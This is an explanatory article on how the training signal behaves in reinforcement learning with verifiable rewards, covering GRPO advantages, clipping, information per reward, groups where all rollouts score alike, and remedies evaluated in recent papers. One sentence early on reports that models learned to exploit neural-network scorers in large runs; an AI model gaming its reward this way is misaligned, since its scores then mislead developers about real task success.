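# How the training signal changes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in language models

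## How verifiable rewards become updates to a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts problems, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. They use it mostly for mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check.

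In RLVR, unlike in pretraining, where the text is fixed, the model generates its own training examples, so every update changes the examples used for later updates. The model may learn a lot from a problem early in a run but nothing from it later, because by then it always solves it. A problem that was too hard at the start may become useful as the model improves.

### One training step

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which researchers call the policy. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and the pass rate, p, is the probability that a rollout on a given prompt passes the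 check.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the settings that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. A verifier scored mathematics rollouts by comparing the final answer, which had to be in a fixed format such as a box, with a reference answer, and it scored programming rollouts by running the code against test cases. Rollouts that kept their reasoning inside designated tags received a second reward of equal weight. The algorithm compared each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts on the same question and used the comparison to adjust the model's parameters. The process then repeated with the updated model. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, the model's average first-attempt score on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

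Nothing in this loop shows the model how to solve a problem, and the accuracy check depends only on the result. DeepSeek chose not to score reasoning tasks with neural networks because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers in large runs. Other groups use similar proportions of prompts and rollouts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and had some processors generate answers while others updated the parameters.

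### The policy gradient and its baseline

The aim is to raise the average reward, J. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward on a prompt is simply its pass rate. The obstacle is that a unit test has no slope: it gives no hint of how the score would change if the model's parameters moved slightly. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the probabilities of the answers and leaving the reward alone. For a prompt x and answers y, J is the sum over all answers of π(y|x) r(y), where π is the policy and r the reward. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient becomes an average over sampled answers:

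∇J = E[ r ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make answer y more probable. The training program samples answers, works out that direction for each, weights it by the reward and averages. In practice it also subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

∇J = E[ (r − b) ∇log π(y|x) ]

The two expressions are equal as long as the baseline b does not depend on the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. The baseline adds the term b E[∇log π], which is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt, and it may even be random, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains.

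The baseline does change the variance. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, then without a baseline every success has weight 1 and the rare failure contributes nothing. With b = 0.99, a success has weight 0.01 and a failure has weight −0.99, so the rare failure contributes most of the expected update.

### Advantages within a group

The difference r − b is the advantage. Earlier systems trained a second network to predict the baseline. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) DeepSeek replaced that network with the average reward of several rollouts on the same question, and named the result Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

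Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

where both statistics come from the group. Suppose that 2 rollouts out of 8 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two upward weights and the six downward weights both total 3.46, so they balance. If all eight rewards had been equal, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have taught nothing.

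Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust the Critic More* that a small slip in the last line of a proof therefore penalizes all the sound reasoning before it.

GRPO departs from the textbook gradient in two places, one of which is harmless. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so the baseline depends on the answer. This multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) also notes, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates. A variant called leave-one-out avoids the problem by averaging only the other rollouts' rewards. In the example above, it gives advantages of +0.857 and −0.286, and multiplying these by 7/8 gives the 0.75 and −0.25 obtained with the plain group mean.

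Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the division doubles the weight of a prompt at p = 0.5 and multiplies it by about ten at p = 0.99. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO approximately maximizes the average of arcsin(√p), while the advantage without division maximizes the average of p. The practical effect is less clear. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with division by the group's standard deviation, with division by the whole batch's, and with no division, and the three performed similarly.

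### Clipping, policy entropy and pass@k

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions, so the model had already changed fifteen times when it learned from the last portion. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each token's advantage A by an importance ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. To limit how far one batch can push the model, the objective takes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A token with a positive advantage gets no further upward push once ρ passes 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further downward push once ρ falls below 1 − ε. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)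 sets the upper margin at 0.28, so a token that began at probability 0.20 gets no further upward push beyond 0.256. DeepSeek used a much larger ε of 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It reported that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while high values could make training unstable.

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. At one position it is −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over the vocabulary, and researchers average it over positions. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Entropy matters to RLVR because the model learns only from answers it samples. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) applies an older result to single tokens: the entropy at a position limits how much information the choice of token there can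 carry about the outcome. If the model would have written "therefore" in almost any case, a pass or a fail reveals little about whether "therefore" was a good choice. Policy entropy is different from the entropy of the reward, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still be right every time.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts on a prompt is correct. For independent rollouts it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the pass rate on that prompt, and a benchmark score averages this over the problems. Pass@1 is the average pass rate, while pass@k at large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@64, while a model that solves every problem one time in ten scores 10% on pass@1 and 99.9% on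 pass@64. Researchers disagree about how RLVR affects pass@k at large k. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) contrasts studies in which RLVR improved the sampling of known solutions, and sometimes narrowed their range, with studies in which prolonged training produced new ones.

### What makes an update informative

An update is informative when it separates better answers from worse ones, raising the probability of the first relative to the second. The policy gradient can be put in a form that makes this visible. Write g₊ for the average of ∇log π over the rollouts that pass and g₋ for its average over those that fail. Because probabilities sum to 1, p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0, and it follows that

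∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

The bracketed term is the direction from failing answers towards passing ones. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, call this direction the Gradient Gap. They prove that convergence depends on how well the update aligns with it, and that performance collapses above a critical step size.

An update can be uninformative in four ways. One is that all the rollouts on a prompt pass or all fail, so there is no contrast to learn from. *ContextRL* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, treats successes too rare to sample as one of two bottlenecks in RLVR.

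The signal may be noisy even when rewards differ within the group, because a handful of rollouts can give such a rough estimate of the gradient that the step is mostly random. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the expected gradient relative to the random variation of its estimate. More rollouts raise this ratio because their errors average out.

More rollouts do not help when the signal is misdirected, because the average signal also points the wrong way. The second bottleneck in *ContextRL* is an example. A verifier given only the final answer will pass a lucky guess that came from bad reasoning, and even an ideal verifier could not always tell the difference with so little context. Rollouts from an outdated version of the model can also bias the update.

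Finally, the signal may be accurate and well measured but redundant, repeating what earlier steps taught. In the first stage of training that *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* describes, the model mostly samples tokens that have already earned reward, and their positive advantages make them even more probable. It rarely samples tokens that might lead to a better solution, so the range of solutions it produces hardly changes, even though each update is correct.

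### How much one reward can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a single pass or fail can convey. The entropy of a binary reward, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per rollout, when the model's probability of success p is 0.5 and the outcome is hardest to predict. The average falls to 0.81 bits at p = 0.25, 0.54 bits at p = 0.125, and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. The curve is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time also yields about 0.08 bits per rollout.

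Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares the information in the reward with the information in seeing the correct answer. If the answer is one token and the model gives it probability p, seeing it conveys −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits, compared with 0.08 from the reward. At p = 0.99, the reward conveys slightly more, but the model has little left to learn. The difference grows with length. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token for pretraining, so 10,000 tokens of ordinary text provide about 30,000 bits, while the reward for a rollout of the same length provides at most one.

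Added up over a whole run, the totals remain small. In experiments for Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which at one bit apiece comes to 320,000 bits. They got the same performance from training a small add-on of 3 million parameters as from training all 8 billion, a result they had expected from the bit count. By the same count DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. (Its extra reward for formatting allows more than two scores per rollout, so the true ceiling is a little higher.)

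Yet with that megabyte the model went from 15.6% to 77.9%. The bound limits the information in the rewards, not the improvement in performance. A lemma in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows why in a related case. Choosing one of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits, but the gain from the choice isn't limited in the same way, because one bit is enough to pick a perfect candidate over a poor one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, suggests that the few bits in RLVR concern success at the task itself, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern words that have no bearing on it. On this account, RLVR works when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour, and it could not teach a model a language from scratch.

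The bound can also overstate how much a model learns. A broken verifier that passed half of all answers at random would produce rewards with a full bit of entropy each, but the model would learn nothing about correctness from them. Even when the verifier is sound, a pass rate near 50% maximises only the reward's contribution to the signal, as Zhu and colleagues caution. The size and direction of the gradient also depend on what the rollouts contain.

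## When every answer in a group gets the same score

When all the rollouts on a prompt pass, or all fail, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. The answers therefore contribute nothing to the update, even though the model spent compute generating them and the verifier scored them correctly. Researchers call such a group degenerate, zero-variance or collapsed.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic case in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. On school mathematics problems, every answer got the same score in 69% of the groups they logged, and a one-line change to the advantage formula raised test accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. They attribute the difference in accuracy to these groups. The 69% is easy to explain, but their explanation of the accuracy gap is doubtful.

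### How often groups are unanimous

Suppose that G rollouts are independent and each passes with probability p. All of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a unanimous group is

D(p, G) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
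| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

Larger groups nearly abolish the problem for prompts of middling difficulty and hardly touch it at the extremes.

Prompts in a training set vary in difficulty, so an estimate based on their average pass rate understates how often groups will be unanimous. For example, two prompts with pass rates of 0.05 and 0.45 have an average of 0.25, for which the table gives 32% at G = 4. But the first prompt yields a unanimous group 81% of the time and the second 13%, which averages to 47%. In the extreme case, a model that always solves a quarter of the prompts and never solves the rest also has an average pass rate of 0.25, and all its groups are unanimous.

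This follows from the bowl shape of D plotted against p. The second derivative of D, G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is never negative, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it. Jensen's inequality generalises this to any number of points, so the average of D over the prompts is at least as large as D at the average pass rate. The difference between the two grows as the pass rates spread further apart.

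Nie and colleagues measured how pass rates varied across prompts at the start of a run, using two rollouts per prompt. The model never passed on 57.5% of prompts and always passed on 22.5%, with an average pass rate of 0.325. If every prompt had that pass rate, 56% of groups would be unanimous. They calculate that the true figure is 90%, which looks too high. Their numbers fit together exactly if they estimated each pass rate from just two rollouts and the model passed once on each of the remaining 20% of prompts. In that case, 80% of the groups were unanimous, still far more than 56%, and the calculation treated chance results from two rollouts as real differences in difficulty. A direct count at G = 4 also found more unanimous groups than a uniform pass rate would produce. Of 800 groups, 54.75% were all wrong and 14.5% all right, for a total of 69.25%, compared with 32% if every prompt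 had a pass rate of 0.25.

### Replacing the group average with a fixed reference

A one-line change sets the advantage to A = 2r − 1, so a pass gets +1 and a fail gets −1 regardless of the other rollouts. This "Sign" advantage is twice the difference between the reward and a constant baseline of 0.5. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected direction of the gradient, and the method needs no extra rollouts.

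In an all-wrong group, Sign pushes down every answer the model sampled. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and on average some of it goes to correct answers. The average of ∇log π over failing answers is ∇log(1 − p), which equals −∇p/(1 − p). An all-wrong group occurs with probability (1 − p)^G and gives each rollout an advantage of −1, so such groups contribute

(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p

to the expected update. Nie and colleagues show that this is proportional to the gradient of pass@G, and conclude that all-wrong groups train the model to succeed at least once in G tries. The connection is looser than it sounds. For a single prompt, both gradients point along ∇p, and any step that raises p raises pass@k for every k. The extra factor matters only across prompts, where it gives more weight to the hard ones.

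The experiment used Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, and answers in the G = 4 runs were limited to 256 tokens. Testing covered all 1,319 test problems and used greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at every position. The group-mean method in the comparison is labeled DrGRPO, but it divides by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does. A third method, TASA, gives each rollout in a unanimous group a weak advantage of +1/G or −1/G.

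| Advantage | G | Runs | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 25.5% | – |
| Group mean | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| TASA | 4 | 7 | 45.9% | 41.2–50.9% |
| Sign | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| Group mean | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| Sign | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

In their explanation, most groups in the group-mean runs at G = 4 provided no training signal, so the model hardly improved and most groups stayed unanimous. The logs of one seed fit this explanation. Under Sign, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%, while under the group mean, about 70% of groups remained unanimous to the end. The recovery at G = 8 is also consistent with it, since larger groups are unanimous less often.

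### What unanimous groups cost

The trouble with this account is that an average over groups already includes the unanimous ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, centring on the group mean only scales the expected gradient by a constant, because the other rollouts' rewards are independent of the answer in question and their terms average to zero:

E[update] = (1 − 1/G) ∇p

With four answers per group (G = 4), the expected signal is 0.75∇p, whether 13% or 96% of the groups are unanimous. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a prompt correctly (p = 0.01), only about 4% of groups are mixed. Those groups provide all of the expected signal, so updates are rarer and larger. Unanimous groups waste compute and make progress uneven, but they do not remove the expected signal.

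Unanimous groups supply at most half of Sign's expected gradient. Its expected update is 2∇p, of which all-wrong groups contribute (1 − p)^(G−1)∇p and all-right groups contribute p^(G−1)∇p. These two contributions never add up to more than ∇p, and at p = 0.25 and G = 4 they make up only 22% of the expected update. Nie and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a method that ignores unanimous groups loses "the majority of available gradient signal".

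The extra signal also brings noise, because an all-wrong group pushes the model strongly away from four particular wrong answers without indicating the right one. If right and wrong answers have gradients of about the same size, the noise grows with the average squared advantage, which is 1 for Sign and (1 − 1/G)p(1 − p) for plain centring. Dividing the squared signal by the noise gives 4 for Sign and (1 − 1/G)/(p(1 − p)) for centring. At G = 4, the two ratios are equal when p = 0.25, but at p = 0.01 the ratio is 76 for centring and still 4 for Sign. So in this simple theory, centring has the higher ratio on the prompts where unanimous groups are most common, even though it discards those groups.

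### Other explanations for the gap

If the missing signal can't account for 45 points, something else in the set-up probably contributed.

Step size is one possible explanation, because all the methods used the same learning rate. Sign gave an advantage of size 1 to each of the 16 rollouts in a step, whereas the group-mean run had non-zero advantages for about five of them on average. A learning rate that suits one method could easily be too low for the other. The best evidence against this explanation is that TASA did better than the rescaled group mean, even though Nie and colleagues calculate that its expected gradient at p = 0.25 is smaller (1.016∇p versus 1.425∇p). Unlike the group mean, TASA gets some signal from unanimous groups. But the expected gradient isn't the whole update, and tuning the learning rate separately for each method would be a more direct test.

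The batches were also very small. The log has 800 groups over 200 steps, or four groups per step. With 69% of groups unanimous, all four would be unanimous in about 23% of steps if they were independent, leaving no reward signal. An average step would have 1.2 mixed groups. Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts per step. At the same rate of unanimity, about 15 of those would be mixed, and a step with no mixed groups would almost never occur.

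Besides using larger groups, the runs at G = 8 accumulated gradients over eight batches per step instead of four and limited answers to 192 tokens. If each batch held one group, as the G = 4 log implies, a step used 64 rollouts instead of 16. For given pass rates, going from four rollouts per group to eight could at most double the share of mixed groups, here from 31% to 62%, while the group-mean method's gain over the untrained model rose from 2.9 points to 56.2.

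Perhaps the most important clue is that the untrained model scored 25.5% with greedy decoding but 81.4% in a second test, which used random sampling and up to 512 tokens on 200 problems of the same kind. In the second test, a group-mean checkpoint scored 85.3% and a Sign checkpoint 93.2%, a gap of about 8 points. Greedy decoding does not normally lower a model's score by 56 points. A length limit, or a checker that looks for the answer after a particular marker, would be a likelier cause. If so, much of what the model learned in 200 steps of Sign training was to finish within the limit and present the answer in the expected form, and the 45-point gap between the methods is weak evidence about learning mathematics.

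Seed variance can't explain the result at G = 4, where the worst Sign run beat the best group-mean run by 34 points. It matters more at G = 8, where excluding one Sign run that reached 93.6% cuts Sign's lead from 4.1 points to about 2, although every Sign run still beat every group-mean run. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, the group mean did better at G = 8. It averaged 32.3% over three runs, while Sign averaged 29.3%, with individual runs at 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%.

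Sign clearly helped in the G = 4 set-up. It is much less clear that groups with identical scores were the reason, or that Sign would help in a run with ordinary batch sizes and a tuned learning rate.

### When the expected gradient itself is small

A theorem that authors often cite alongside this problem concerns something else. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, consider one prompt, with V its average reward and σ the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the model might give. They prove that

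‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw token scores. If almost all the probability lies on answers with the same reward, σ is small and the gradient must be small too. This holds however far the average reward is from its maximum.

For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)), so moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.01 lowers the bound by a factor of three. The gradient itself, ∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋), shrinks by a factor of about 25 if the distance between the passing and failing directions, g₊ and g₋, stays the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces that factor to about five.

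The σ in the theorem is a property of the policy, and a group can be unanimous by chance even when σ is large. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.25, 32% of groups of four are unanimous, although σ is 0.433, close to its maximum of 0.5. Sampling more answers per prompt makes unanimous groups rarer but does not change σ. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a large σ does not guarantee a useful gradient. The bound applies to each prompt separately. Raising the learning rate, or using an optimizer such as Adam that rescales the gradient of the batch, increases every prompt's contribution alike, so the contributions of prompts with a small σ remain negligible compared with the others.

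To show that the effect does not depend on sampling, Razin and colleagues used small classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained the classifiers to spread their probability over several labels, and then, for some of the inputs, rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the rewarded label succeeded quickly.

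The same pattern appeared in language models, though the models were small and the rewards were graded. On NarrativeQA, where a model answers questions about a text, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101 with the best of ten settings of the learning rate, sampling temperature and entropy bonus. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. On such prompts, the policy has to change before reinforcement learning can help much, and a larger group or a different baseline won't be enough.

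### The unanimous share as a warning sign

A training program already computes every reward, so it can count unanimous groups for free. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, names the share the Advantage Collapse Rate and proposes it as an early diagnostic. The study covers 245 configurations: five sizes of Qwen2.5 model from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The average rate over the first 100 steps correlated with final accuracy on MATH-500 at r = −0.785. The fitted line is

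accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × rate

so it predicts about 45% for a run with an early rate of 0.2 and 31% for one with a rate of 0.7.

Model size confounds this correlation. Before any reinforcement learning, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.8% on MATH-500 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.4%. In a test that varied only size, the two smallest models had early rates above 0.7 and the three largest had rates below 0.4. Small models fail more problems, so they would have more all-wrong groups and lower final scores even if unanimous groups did no harm. A correlation within each model size would be more persuasive.

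The study's other tests change one setting at a time, and they weaken the case further. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the rate from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy was highest, at 66%, with a temperature of 0.3 and fell to 56% at 1.0. Going from two rollouts per group to three raised accuracy from 51.0% to 58.7%. Going from three to eight cut the rate from 0.34 to 0.15 but raised accuracy only to 59.0%.

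*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong prompts and relative test performance. A similar doubt applies here, because a better model will have fewer all-wrong prompts whatever made it better. The share is a useful measure of wasted rollouts, but these correlations don't establish how much the waste reduces accuracy.

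### Virtual rewards and other baselines

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* also proposes a remedy. When the rate in a batch exceeds a threshold that adapts during training, the algorithm adds K virtual rewards to each unanimous group before it computes the mean and standard deviation. K is G times the square root of the rate, rounded up. The virtual rewards don't correspond to any answers and only shift the baseline that the real rewards are compared with.

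With eight rollouts per group and just over half of the groups unanimous, K is 6. If all eight answers are wrong, the virtual rewards fall in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.017. The real rewards of 0 lie below the mean, and each rollout gets an advantage of −0.73. The scale of the virtual rewards doesn't matter in this case, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If all eight answers are right, the virtual rewards fall from 6/7 to 1/7 and each rollout gets an advantage of +0.73. The paper proves that every rollout in a unanimous group receives the same advantage, negative if all are wrong and positive if all are right, so for these groups the method is a milder version of Sign.

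Virtual rewards reportedly improved on plain GRPO by about four to six points on average across seven benchmarks, and reduced the share of unanimous groups from between 28% and 45% to between 11% and 18%. In repeated runs with five seeds on four of the models, virtual rewards did better in all eight comparisons. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for instance, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 58.6% to 67.2%. On GSM8K, however, plain GRPO left all six models below their untrained scores, and five of the six were still below with virtual rewards. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% before training, 71.8% after plain GRPO and 77.4% after GRPO with virtual rewards. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reducing the harm GRPO does to a model's accuracy. The untrained models were given the better of two prompts, though, which may account for part of the drop.

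Other methods get a training signal from unanimous groups by using a baseline that can't reach 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues use (c + 1)/(n + 2) after c passes in n rollouts, which is the mean of a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. Eight failures then give a baseline of 0.1, so each wrong answer scores slightly below it. *EBPO* (2026) draws on results from other prompts on the same topic and reports an average improvement of 11.28% over GRPO at G = 8. Like Sign, both methods assume that pushing against a set of wrong answers, or towards a set of right ones, helps more than the added noise hurts. If that assumption is wrong, they should do less harm than Sign, because their advantages in unanimous groups are smaller.

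### Sampling until the groups disagree

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, instead discards unanimous groups. Its dynamic sampling keeps a prompt only if at least one rollout is right and at least one is wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, each batch has fewer useful prompts as the model masters more of the training set, and the gradient becomes noisier.

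If a share D of groups is unanimous, the system has to sample 1/(1 − D) groups on average to get one mixed group. At a share of 69%, that is about 3.2 groups. Zhang and colleagues apply the same formula to all-wrong groups alone, which made up more than 35% of prompts in their runs. That implies at least 1.5 times as much sampling.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training. When every processor must wait for the others to finish, the few longest answers take up most of the generation time, and additional prompts can run alongside them. In its experiment, the version with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner. The argument applies only to elapsed time on hardware with spare capacity, and total computation still rises.

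The groups that dynamic sampling filters out would have contributed nothing to the GRPO update, so the filter doesn't change the update's expected direction. It does change the update's size and noise, because the batch now contains the full number of mixed groups. The effect is like using a larger batch whenever more groups are unanimous. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards very hard and very easy prompts, and so biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty. This is a fair criticism when dynamic sampling is compared with *Reinforce-Ada*'s own method, which gives harder prompts more rollouts and so changes which prompts the model learns from, but not when it is compared with unfiltered GRPO.

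Larger groups are the other obvious remedy. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tested their effect more cleanly than the GSM8K comparison did, by varying the group size while keeping the total at 512 rollouts per update. Its method adds a score for the quality of each attempt, so rollouts with the same outcome can still receive different scores. The improvement over pass/fail training was largest with groups of 8, smaller with 16 and almost zero with 32, as one would expect if the method works by recovering signal from unanimous groups.

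If the total number of answers is fixed, though, groups of 32 allow only 16 prompts per update, compared with 64 for groups of eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared group sizes from 4 to 32 on models with 7 billion parameters. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct problems. When compute was held equal instead, small groups were preferable at low budgets and large groups at high ones. The 28.4% result therefore does not necessarily mean that groups of four will fail.

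### Whether the share grows during training

Under the formula, the chance that a prompt produces a unanimous group falls and then rises as the model's pass rate on that prompt increases. With eight rollouts, the chance is 92% at a pass rate of 1%, below 1% at a pass rate of 50%, and 92% again at a pass rate of 99%. The share of unanimous groups across a whole training set depends on how many prompts are at each pass rate.

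In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per group, and found that zero-variance groups became more common. Of 16,882 steps, 58.8% produced such groups, and the proportion rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% in the late stage. In these groups, the only remaining influence on the model was a penalty for drifting from its starting point. They conclude that the problem does not go away as the model trains. But their figures combine all-right and all-wrong groups, and a model that is learning well will produce more and more all-right groups. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept increasing as training went on.

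In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a student project at Stanford University, Gupta counted all-wrong and all-right groups separately. The project trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The algorithm used the leave-one-out baseline with eight rollouts per group. The share of groups in which every answer got the same score was 28% at the first step and 29% at the last, 100 steps later. Over those steps, groups made up entirely of well-formed but wrong answers fell from 27% of all groups to 1%, while all-right groups rose from 1% to 24%.

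The reward in this project had three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for no answer. A group could therefore count as mixed just because some rollouts gave no answer, and a pass/fail reward would have produced more unanimous groups. The project also tested only one small model on one game. Still, the total share of unanimous groups was a poor guide to whether the model was stuck, since it stayed flat while the proportion of correct rollouts rose from 23% to 54%.

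## Training on problems the model already solves

As a model improves, groups whose rollouts are all correct become more common, as they did in Gupta's run. When nearly every rollout on the training problems earns the maximum reward, the training set has reached reward saturation, and the model should learn almost nothing more from it with GRPO. Harder problems would help, but they are expensive to write and check. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model could still learn from the problems it had solved.

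They trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 4,300 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The starting model had solved each problem in all eight attempts. Training made two passes through the problems, with eight rollouts per group. They tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, four in mathematics and four in science, general reasoning and following instructions.

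### Four places to intervene

Yang and colleagues tried to restore a training signal at four points in the process:

- **Data.** They added irrelevant information to each problem or rephrased it, so that the model might sometimes slip.
- **Rollouts.** They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, or filled two of the eight places in each group with deliberately wrong answers.
- **Reward.** They added a second score to the pass/fail one. It came from a network trained to rate answers, or from a language model that judged either the reasoning or how far an answer differed from the rest of its group.
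- **Advantage.** They added k imaginary rewards of 0 to the group before computing its mean and standard deviation. This "zero-padding" resembles the virtual rewards described earlier.

The table gives the average score over the eight benchmarks.

| Stage | Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| – | Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Data | Irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
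| Data | Rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Rollouts | Higher temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Rollouts | Deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Reward | Rating network | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Reward | Judge of reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Reward | Judge of diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Advantage | Zero-padding, k = 2 | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Advantage | Zero-padding, k = 3 | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Only the deliberately wrong answers and the rating network beat ordinary GRPO on both models. When the 1.7B runs were repeated with three seeds, the runs with wrong answers still did better, averaging 32.04 against 29.38 for GRPO, and the worst of them beat the best run without wrong answers.

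On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's average from 31.0 to 38.9, so the model still learned a good deal from problems it had supposedly mastered. Using deliberately wrong answers produced almost the same average, 38.8. That method's overall lead over GRPO on the 4B model came mostly from two tests of following instructions and from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where it scored 40.4 and GRPO scored 31.3. Before this training, the model had scored 38.9 on GPQA-Diamond, so most of that difference arose because GRPO lowered the score. On the 1.7B model, using wrong answers did help with mathematics, giving an average of 29.5 compared with GRPO's 26.5.

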